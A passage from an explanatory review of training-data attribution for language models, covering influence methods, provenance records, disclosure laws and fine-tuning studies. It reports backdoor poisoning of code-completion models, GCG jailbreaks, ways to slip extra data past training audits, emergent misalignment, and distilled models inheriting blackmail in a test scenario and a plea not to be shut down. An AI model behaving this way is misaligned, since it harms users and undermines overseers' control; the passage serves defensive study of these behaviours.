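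$$-\text{Cov}\big(L(z_i, \theta),\, \phi(\theta)\big).$$

The method samples versions of the model by continuing training with random noise added to every step and a pull back toward the original parameters. The noise moves parameters furthest where the loss is flat, so the samples contain the information that the inverse Hessian would provide. In the earlier two-parameter model, with curvatures of 0.99 and 0.01, the noise gives the second parameter about 99 times the variance of the first, which is also the ratio of the inverse curvatures. The pull acts like damping. For small changes, the method gives the same answer as a damped influence function, and for larger ones it can also capture effects that a linear formula misses.

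The method works with any layer type and can estimate how much each training token influences each output token. In Pythia 2.8B, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

The compute needed for Bayesian influence functions grows with the number of samples, because each sample requires computing the loss on every candidate text and query. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 samples in a timing test with 18 queries and 400 sequences of up to 150 tokens. On the largest Pythia models they tested, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC. Most of that advantage came from avoiding EK-FAC's initial curvature estimate, for which they used a million passages. After that estimate, EK-FAC needs only one gradient per candidate, so it requires less compute than the Bayesian method when the set of candidates is large enough. In their slides on *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free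 Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters as current limits. Dolma 3 Mix has about 120,000 times that many tokens.

The method's low accuracy on language models is a more immediate problem. It roughly matched EK-FAC in retraining tests with an image classifier, but with a fine-tuned 14-million-parameter Pythia model its LDS was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient similarity. That score was the best from a wide search over settings such as the strength of the pull. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling techniques and expect to close it, but they don't yet have a reliable way to choose the settings.

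### Replaying the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximations in influence functions by differentiating the trained model's output through the training run with respect to the weight of each training example.

Suppose a model outputs one number, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each training example. The examples are 2 and then 4, so the output moves to 1 and then to 2.5. Each example's influence is calculated by working backwards from the last step. That step moved the output by 1.5, so the 4 has an influence of 1.5. The first step moved it by 1, but the next step halved that effect, so the 2 has an influence of 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from 2.5 predicts an output of 2 without the first example, which matches the result of retraining. Subtracting both influences predicts an output of 0.5 without either example, but the true output is 0, because the formula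 doesn't account for how the two steps interact.

A real model's backward calculation needs the parameters and optimizer state from every training step, and storing them all would take far too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm instead saves a few checkpoints and reruns the steps between them when it needs the missing states (*GUILD*, 2026). For a run of $T$ steps, *MathaMAGICal* (2026) gives the computation as $T + T \log T$ training steps and the memory as $\log T$ states.

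MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two runs can differ only because of the training examples. Its results therefore apply to one particular model. To predict the average behavior of newly trained models, researchers would have to repeat the calculation for several random seeds.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma 2B, fine-tuned by training only a small set of added parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data. These scores are not comparable with the LDS of STRIDE or LoRIF, because fixing the seed removes training noise from the test and removing 1% of the data is a much smaller change than removing half.

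Each query costs three to five times as much as training the model. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, that would be roughly $8 million to $14 million for one output. The training run must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights have predictable effects, and many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the calculation after a few hundred training steps often suffices, but this leaves out the data used in the skipped steps.

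*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed per query. It estimates the influences for individual queries from a limited number of replays, each of which measures a weighted sum of many queries' influences. For 500 queries to a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on short stories, 50 replays gave an LDS of 0.39 and 100 gave 0.55, compared with 0.995 for a separate replay per query. Someone with only 50 important queries would do better to run a separate replay for each.

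### Retrieval and a language-model judge

Some investigations begin with a visible flaw in the output. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, consider a company that fine-tunes a code-completion model on public code. An attacker has planted files that make the model write insecure code when a certain trigger appears. A user reports a bad completion, and the company wants to find the files responsible. Their tool, CodeTracer, needs only the report and the fine-tuning data:

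1. GPT-4.1 summarizes the flaw, including what makes it unsafe and how an attacker might disguise it, and copies out the dangerous code.
2. A code encoder turns this code and every function in the training files into vectors. The tool keeps the 500 files with the most similar functions.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the summary and answers whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

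Gao and colleagues mixed 80,000 ordinary Python files with 20 planted ones, or 140 for one type of attack. They tested eight attacks and three flaws, such as disabled certificate checks in web requests. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.33. After they removed the files it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. CodeTracer remained accurate when there were 8 million ordinary files and when attackers padded their code or added comments meant to mislead the judge.

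Ten competing methods missed between 17% and 100% of the planted files, but several of them trace text in a prompt rather than in training data. Gao and colleagues left out gradient methods because companies rarely save gradients during fine-tuning. A company that still has the model could recompute the gradients, so a comparison with LoGra or EK-FAC would have been useful.

The tool's false positive rate also makes it seem more accurate than it is. In one test, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 ordinary files, a rate that rounds to zero. But only 20 files had been planted, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were innocent. The rate could never have exceeded about 0.6%, because the judge examines only 500 files. Deleting 40 harmless files would matter little, but accusing their authors would be serious. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*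 adds that the three flaws are common in ordinary code, so the result depends on how many similar files the clean data contained. It also notes that the same model family writes the summary and judges the candidates.

CodeTracer works because the planted files contain the flaw that the model later reproduces. Its search does not depend on the model that wrote the bad code, so it would return the same files for a model that had never trained on them. The evidence that the flagged files mattered came from the retraining test. In the Space Needle example, a judge could recognize a paraphrase that gives the date as 1962 but would reject a page about another tower, even if that page had made the answer more likely.

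A judge can also miss the cause when the relevant text looks harmless, as in experiments where such text passed on a trait to the model. The summary would describe the trait, but neither the retrieval step nor the judge would find any data that matched it.

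## Records of where training data came from

When a tool such as CodeTracer flags a planted file, the company still has to find out who wrote it, how it got into the training data and whether the same source supplied other files. The file's text rarely contains this information, so the company has to store it separately in a provenance record.

### What a record should contain

A record meant for attribution needs more than a web address. The table lists six useful items and where to find them for Dolma 3, the training data of the Olmo 3 base models.

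| Item | Use in attribution | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source address and crawl date | Finding the page in the version the crawler copied | In the record of each web page |
| License | Checking what the author allows others to do with the text | One license for the whole collection |
| Filters and edits | Explaining why a text is shorter than the original | Scores and deleted passages in each record |
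| Model that wrote the text | Tracing traits that can pass from one model to another through generated text | Named for each dataset in the paper |
| Mixture weight | Knowing how often training repeated the text | Depends on topic and quality rank |
| Position in training | Choosing checkpoints from before and after the text | Has to be worked out from the data files and their order |

The crawl date matters because web pages change, so the address alone may lead to text the model never trained on. The mixture weight affects influence estimates. An influence function predicts the effect of removing one copy of a document, so if training repeated the document seven times, removing all seven copies should have about seven times that effect.

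### One web page's path through Dolma 3

A sample of the Dolma 3 pool on Hugging Face includes a web page about how to investigate Clinical Commissioning Groups, then new health bodies in England. The page's record has fields for its URL, its crawl date and the Common Crawl release it came from (2024-42).

Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 such releases, containing 252.6 billion documents. They extracted the text from each page's HTML, which can lose a license that appears only as a link or an image. Their filters then removed spam, adult content, very short or long documents and text in other languages, leaving 38.8 billion documents. The surviving page's record includes a score of 0.93 for being English and the numbers of any sentences that broke certain rules. The pool contains no records for rejected pages, so users cannot tell from it why a particular page is missing.

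Deduplication makes a document's source harder to trace. Ettinger and colleagues first removed exact copies, which made up 67% of the documents. The record for the page on health bodies shows that it had three exact duplicates but omits their addresses, so a user cannot tell whether the surviving address belongs to the original publisher.

They then grouped near-identical documents and kept only the one with the latest crawl date from each group. If a newspaper published an article in 2015 and another site copied it in 2023, the copy may be the only version left in the corpus. The record gives the group's ID and size, so someone with the data from before deduplication could look up the other documents in the group.

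The last round of deduplication removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each. It cut 14% of the remaining text, much of it headers and footers. Footers often contain the copyright notice, so a page can lose the statement of who owns it. The record lists the ranges the program removed, so a reader can at least tell that text is missing.

*Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier version of the corpus, in which a filter for repeated web addresses removed 53.2% of the documents. If a page had changed between crawls, the filter kept only one version.

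Next, classifiers sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose the share of each topic, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and predicted which mixture would work best. The page on health bodies may appear in the final mix several times or not at all, depending on its quality rank within its topic.

### From documents to training batches

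According to OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the guide to Ai2's training software, developers convert text into long arrays of token numbers before training. The training program reads these arrays, not documents with records attached. The simplest loading method joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, so a document can be split between two sequences, and a sequence can contain several unrelated documents.

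Olmo 3 used sequences of 8,192 tokens in pretraining. The page on health bodies probably has fewer than 2,000, so it would share its sequence with other pages. An influence method that scores whole sequences would give all of these pages one shared score. The loader can also pack documents so that it splits only those longer than a sequence, but a packed sequence still mixes sources.

Simple arithmetic converts a sequence's number into the position of its text in the training data. With 8,192 tokens per sequence, sequence number 1,000,000, counting from zero, starts at token 8,192,000,000, which is 32.8 gigabytes into the data at 4 bytes per token. MaxText, a training library that can read Ai2's data files, builds an index that turns a sequence number into a file and a position within it. For another common training format, the index files described in NVIDIA's *datasets package* store the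 length and position of each sequence.

These numbers locate the tokens but do not include a web address. To find the address, the developers need another table that links each stretch of the array to a document's record. Without it, a researcher could turn the tokens back into text and search the pool for a match, which works unless several documents contain the same text.

Finding out when a model trained on a document also requires the shuffled order of the sequences. A program can regenerate this order if the developers saved the random seed and kept the same software and files. The Olmo 3 mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens, but Ettinger and colleagues stopped pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model after 5.5 trillion, so the order is needed to identify the roughly 7% of the mix that was not used to pretrain that model.

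The published mix is also a reconstruction of the training data. It includes every document that contributed at least one token, so the model may have trained on only part of a given document.

### Rewritten text

Rewriting can break the link to a source more thoroughly than deduplication does. Ettinger and colleagues label about 58 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mix as synthetic. They made one of the synthetic datasets, CraneMath, by having Alibaba's Qwen3 model rewrite mathematical web pages that another project had selected for a dataset called FineMath.

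A complete record for a CraneMath passage would include the original page's address, the prompt, and the exact version of Qwen3. Searching for the rewritten passage would not reliably find the original page. Some synthetic texts have no single source page. For the TinyMATH dataset, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 new problems from each of 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark.

The license for synthetic text can also depend on the model that generated it. SwallowMath, a dataset of rewritten mathematics, was generated with Meta's Llama models and carried additional restrictions. Ettinger and colleagues created CraneMath by using SwallowMath's prompt with a different model to avoid those restrictions.

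Ai2 advertises Olmo 3 as having "full traceability back to training data". That fairly describes access to the data, but it is a less accurate description of how well a training passage can be traced to its original author.

### Audits, dataset cards and Croissant

Poor records are especially common for fine-tuning data, which developers often assemble from other people's collections of datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) describes an audit of 44 such collections, containing 1,858 datasets. Legal and AI experts guided the work of tracing each dataset's sources, license and conditions of use.

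The audit found that dataset creators increasingly used software licenses. These licenses were written for programs, so they can leave it unclear what users may do with a collection of other people's text or with a model trained on it. The project's online tool, the Data Provenance Explorer, lets developers filter datasets by characteristics such as license and generates a provenance card for the datasets they select.

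The audit's records describe datasets, not individual examples. They would help a researcher who had traced an answer to one fine-tuning dataset and wanted to know where that dataset came from. For instance, a record of who or what wrote the matching examples could have helped explain why the OLMo 2 model gave the wrong knowledge cutoff.

The most common form of documentation is the dataset card, a web page that describes a dataset's contents. The card for Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* lists the number of tokens and documents from each source and places the collection under the Open Data Commons Attribution License. That license does not establish what the author of each web page permits. The card also refers users to other sources for some of the data, including RedPajama for the arXiv papers. Tracing one of those papers therefore depends on RedPajama's records remaining online.

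Croissant makes this kind of documentation readable by software. As *Croissant* (2024) explains, it extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant description has four layers:

- The metadata layer gives the dataset's name, version and license.
- The resource layer lists the files.
- The structure layer describes how the files form records. It can, for example, join each image to a row in a table.
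- The semantic layer explains what the fields mean for machine learning.

Search engines can find datasets described in Croissant, and common training frameworks can load them directly. An extension for responsible AI adds further documentation, but Croissant leaves the data files unchanged, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). A program can use a Croissant description to find the field that contains the crawl address, but not to recover addresses that the developers discarded.

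### Hashes and signed manifests

Anyone can edit a dataset card, and a dataset's files can change after publication. A manifest makes such changes detectable by listing a hash for every file or document. With a cryptographic hash function, changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash. If the developer signs the manifest with a private key, others can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since.

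A Merkle tree reduces a long manifest to one hash. A program hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which the developer publishes. To prove later that a document was on the list, the developer reveals the document and one neighboring hash from each level of the tree. For the Dolma 3 pool's 10 billion documents, that would be 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte, and the other documents could stay secret.

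The proof applies only to the exact text, because an extra space would make the hashes differ. It also doesn't show what the model was trained on, since a developer could sign a list of harmless documents and train the model on something else.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether a model was trained on the listed data. The developer gives a trusted auditor a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The auditor then combines several checks that each take less computation than repeating the whole run. A repeat would take as much computation as the original, and small hardware differences would still produce slightly different parameters.

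The developer first has to derive the random seed from the data. For documents $d_1, \dots, d_a$ and a hash function $H$, the seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $\circ$ joins the hashes together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a short number that the developer may choose. The seed determines both the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces one document in the transcript, the seed changes, and so does the entire order. The false order would no longer fit the checkpoints. This also prevents a developer from designing documents that push the model toward chosen parameters, because the developer has to fix the documents before knowing when the model will train on them.

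The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint fits the data. Models temporarily overfit to text they have just trained on, which Choi and colleagues measure as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - L(d, W)$$

for a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$. Suppose the loss on both the document and the held-out text is 3.0 before the model trains on the document. At the next checkpoint, the loss is 2.6 on the document and 2.9 on the held-out text, so $M$ rises from 0 to 0.3. In an honest transcript, the largest rise should usually come just after the model trained on the document.

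The auditor also measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps. If a segment looks suspicious, the auditor retrains it from the previous checkpoint and compares the result with the one in the transcript.

Choi and colleagues tried these checks mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. When they joined checkpoints from two runs, the parameters jumped at the join and traces of the earlier data disappeared. Filling the gap with invented intermediate checkpoints hid the jump, but those checkpoints failed the overfitting test. The test also distinguished segments trained on all the listed data from segments where some of it had been skipped, even when the skipped share was small.

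Undisclosed extra data was harder to detect. The overfitting test cannot find it, because the auditor does not know which documents to test. When the researchers secretly added 5% code from GitHub to one segment, the parameters moved further than usual, and retraining the segment confirmed the difference.

Checking 1% of the data with the new tests would take about 1.3% of the computation used in training, or $26,000 for a $2 million run. Retraining suspicious segments costs extra and requires hardware that can reproduce the original run.

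The proof has several gaps:

- An attacker could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught. Choi and colleagues say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, and 250 poisoned documents would be far too few to notice.
- The seed has to depend on data that exist before training, so the method does not cover reinforcement learning.
- The auditor has to see the data, the parameters and the code. Choi and colleagues suggest using a secure computer cluster that both sides trust, but they have not built one.
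- Overfitting appears weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, so the test may work less well on mid-training data.

The checks are also heuristics, with no mathematical guarantee that they would catch a new attack. Even if they worked perfectly, they would show only which tokens the model was trained on, not where the text came from or how it affected a particular answer.

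### The European Union's public summaries

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

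In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for public summaries of training content. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must use the template, whereas the Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary (WilmerHale, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*).

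The six-page template covers general information about the model, then its data sources by type: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and other sources. The final section covers the removal of illegal content and respect for copyright opt-outs. Under the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. Its stated purpose is to help people exercise their legal rights, especially over copyright and personal data.

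For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026. They found four, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored these four and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 on 242 criteria. The percentages below combine the scores using weights the researchers chose.

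| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

It is unclear whether Microsoft meant its document to meet the legal requirement. In it, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows privacy laws.

These scores measure how well a provider completed the form, not how well an outsider could trace the model's behavior. Bria scored highly partly because its summary says the model trained only on licensed data, about which the template asks relatively little. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, but Mistral had published no summary, so someone looking for the source of a fact that Bielik learned in pretraining would find the most important data missing.

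Enforcement may have improved disclosure since January, but Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic still did not disclose their training data.

### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish documentation on their websites covering the sources of their datasets, the types of content and any modifications. It applies to systems released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022, according to CADE's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defense.

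California's AB 2013 requires "high-level" information without defining the term. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) adds that the law has no compliance mechanism and no provisions on trade secrets. Developers can therefore disagree about how much they have to reveal. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the legislature wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems and judge how much confidence to place in them. That is a more modest aim than attribution.

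### What outsiders can learn from the disclosures

Neither law requires developers to publish the training text, a list of the documents or the order in which they were used. An outsider who wanted to know why a commercial model generated a plea not to be shut down could learn that it was trained on crawled websites and synthetic conversations, but could not find the particular texts or estimate their influence.

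The disclosures are more useful when they name a public dataset. If a developer lists DCLM-baseline, anyone can search that dataset's index for a phrase. A match would show that the phrase was available to the developer, who might still have filtered out that document before training. Answers to the EU template's questions about synthetic data can also reveal which other models wrote some of the training text. That gives researchers a possible source for an inherited trait, but to test whether the trait came from there, they would need the generated examples or the ability to train a model on similar ones.

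## Tracing behaviors learned in fine-tuning

Researchers can often test the effect of suspect post-training examples by deleting them and retraining the model, which would take too much compute for pretraining data. Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, has 939,343 example conversations. A typical training run on it processes at most 600 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3.

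The question is also narrower for fine-tuning. Developers of open models such as OLMo publish checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training, so a researcher can look for the training examples that caused a specific difference between two checkpoints.

Retraining is the most useful test of a ranking of fine-tuning examples, and it takes little enough compute that studies should include it. They should also check whether a method that needs less compute, such as having a language model read every example, finds the same data.

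### Tracing a behavior with a probe

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a form of preference tuning that makes the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO and found an unintended change. Both versions refused harmful requests. When the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", the model still refused before DPO but complied 7.6% of the time afterward.

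They traced this change using vectors from inside the earlier model:

1. They collected 150 prompts that triggered the behavior. For each one, they ran a harmful and a harmless answer through the model, averaged the vectors at layer 20 over each answer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.
2. The mean of the 150 differences gave them a probe, a direction that stands for the behavior.
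3. For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's average from the accepted answer's.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of this difference to the probe.

With a probe of (1, 0), a pair with the difference (2, 1) scores 0.89, so training on it should encourage the behavior. A pair with the difference (−2, 1) scores −0.89, so training on it should discourage the behavior.

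In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Ai2 had sampled the answers from 20 language models and used GPT-4o to choose the best, so the mislabeled pairs came from an ordinary automated process. Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, repeated the DPO training and measured how often the new model complied. The gradient method was LESS, and the judge was a language model that rated each answer's toxicity.

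| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | – |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | $30 |
| LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | $320 |
| Judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | $500 |

Retraining therefore confirmed that all three methods had found pairs that contributed to the behavior. The best method depended on how many pairs were removed. The results for random removal differ by up to 1.5 points, so smaller gaps between the methods may be noise.

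The $30 figure excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 3.2 million answers to 8,000 candidate prompts and had GPT-5 mini rate them. LESS also used these 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them. The probe is therefore cheap mainly for someone who already has examples of the behavior.

Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs reduced compliance further, to 1.7%, but the model's score on school mathematics dropped from 72.5% to about 68%. Swapping random pairs lowered the score by a similar amount. Xiao and Aranguri got the largest reduction in compliance by using a record of which model wrote each answer. When they removed all the pairs from the four most over-represented models, compliance fell to between 1.2% and 3.3%, depending on the ranking method. They did not report a comparison with four models picked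 at random.

They had found the behavior by comparing ordinary user prompts with training pairs and grouping those with similar scores. Other groups showed the model learning to bold its headings and give longer answers to greetings. A person still had to read the groups and notice which one was dangerous.

*Concept Influence* (2026), which also combines attribution with interpretability, argues that attribution methods often favor superficial similarity. Probes are meant to match examples by meaning instead.

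### Gradients for a million examples

The mislabeled pairs were visibly harmful, but fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety when no example looks harmful. He et al. (2024) fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attacks on the model then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made this kind of search fast enough for a full fine-tuning dataset. All six authors list an affiliation with DatologyAI, a data-curation company, so they have a commercial interest in showing that better data selection works.

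SimpleLoRIF stores the same rank-1 gradients as LoRIF but drops the curvature correction, because the goal is only to rank examples for removal, not to predict how much the loss would change.

It also computes gradients for only the last four blocks of the model. Backpropagation starts at the output, so it can stop after those four blocks, which avoids most of the backward calculation.

Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which mathematics questions a model would newly solve after training. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model learned to solve gets a higher score than one it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little.

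With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, they processed all of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors, which costs about $16 at $2 per processor-hour. In Xiao and Aranguri's study, LESS took 128 processor-hours for fewer than half as many examples, but the model was more than ten times as large.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a hard case for attribution because the training examples and the harmful answers have no topic in common.

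Reddy and colleagues collected misaligned answers to non-coding questions from two models fine-tuned in this way, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by how similar their gradients were to the gradients of the misaligned answers.

| Model that computed the gradients | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After, with its own misaligned answers | After, with the other model's answers |
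|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

An AUC of 0.865 means that the insecure example had the higher score in 86.5% of random pairs of one insecure and one secure example. The separation was weak for Qwen. When Reddy and colleagues gave the Qwen model Mistral's misaligned answers, secure code scored higher in three-quarters of the pairs. An investigator who did not already know which examples were insecure would have blamed the secure ones.

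Reddy and colleagues take the rise after fine-tuning as evidence that gradients connect the code to the harmful answers. Familiarity could also explain the rise, because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones, and familiarity alone can change an example's gradient. A test with insecure code that the models had never trained on would help to distinguish these explanations.

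The researchers did not retrain either model without the top-ranked examples or try a method that needs less compute on this task. A judge that looks for security flaws would probably separate the two kinds of code well, as CodeTracer's judge did with planted files.

### SafeTulu

The retraining evidence for SimpleLoRIF comes from a different experiment. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

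They fine-tuned four models on it and attacked them with GCG, a standard method that appends an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The table gives the attack's success rate, averaged over three training runs. The three middle columns give the rate after removing 20% of the data at random, with a Qwen 3 8B judge, or with the older gradient method of He and colleagues.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random | Judge | Older gradient method | SafeTulu |
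|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of up to 22%, the relative drop for Qwen from 47.7% to 37.0%. In an attack that spreads the harmful request over several turns of conversation, the success rate fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed about the same.

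The comparison with the judge is less one-sided than it appears in the table. When Reddy and colleagues varied the amount of data removed for Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best at 10%, with a success rate of 35.0%, compared with 33.7% for gradients, a difference within the noise. Gradient filtering kept improving up to 20%, whereas the judge's choices began to make the model easier to attack. At 40%, gradient filtering had also lost its benefit.

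The judge's task also differed, because its instructions were to penalize things such as profanity and financial advice without disclaimers, not to identify examples that might weaken refusals. Reddy and colleagues did not test a probe or representation similarity, so a method without gradients might have done as well.

It's hard to say why the removed examples matter. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two safety datasets within Tulu 3, including some plain refusals. It also removed many simple arithmetic stories, and it removed examples with Python error messages 1.7 times as often as others in the same set. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a habit of immediate compliance. They call these patterns suggestive and did not retrain a model with only one type of example removed, such as those with error messages.

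The gradients came from a small Qwen model, yet the filter also worked for Llama and Olmo. In the insecure code experiment, by contrast, scores depended heavily on the model. Reddy and colleagues think general safety degradation may be less model-specific than emergent misalignment. SafeTulu is therefore better evidence for using gradients as a general filter than for using them to explain one model's behavior.

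### Behaviors that filtering does not remove

The methods above worked on a behavior that may be unusually easy to filter. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven behaviors that appear during Olmo 3 7B's fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To save computation, they trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original fine-tuning data.

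One study ranked training examples using a probe, a language-model judge, activation differences like those of Xiao and Aranguri, and EK-FAC, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. For most behaviors, none of the methods did better than removing random examples. Refusal was the clear exception, and the judge and the probe worked best for it.

About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid". Removing 10% of the data did not reduce the model's use of such phrases. When Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training examples, the retrained model used bold type just as often.

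Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviors, so the examples that seem responsible were not necessary. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the habits of an AI assistant during mid-training, which included Tulu 3, and that almost any fine-tuning data can bring them out. If so, searching the fine-tuning data cannot find the source, which lies in an earlier stage. Refusal did not increase with coding problems alone, but it returned when they added the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for it.

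One experiment tested whether attribution methods worked at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment when a model is fine-tuned on them, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 examples from the mix.

| Ranking method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
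| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC used the most compute of any method, about two hours on eight H200 processors, and barely improved on random removal. A judge that read the examples worked better here and used less compute. But the risky advice was easy to recognize and made up half the data, which is rarely the case in practice.

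### Traits that students inherit from teachers

Developers often fine-tune one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher), a process called distillation. The student can then acquire traits of the teacher that are not clear from any single answer.

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* describes experiments with Gemini 3 Flash before its post-training. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fine-tuned model picked up two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's traits, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither trait appeared when the researchers used the original Olmo answers to the same prompts.

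They then guessed which prompts mattered. For the confusion about dates, they chose the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened for blackmail, using 540 prompts that involved roleplay.

If an example is deleted, the student model generalizes from the teacher's other answers, while a replacement gives it a different example to follow. Google DeepMind points out that attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples. When any large enough part of the data can cause a trait, that effect is close to zero for every example, so even a perfect estimate would not help trace the trait.

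These experiments involved retraining, so they give direct causal evidence. However, the researchers guessed the categories and used a language model to sort the answers, rather than finding the prompts with an attribution method. For blackmail, almost every category they tried had some effect, including a set of only 89 refusals.

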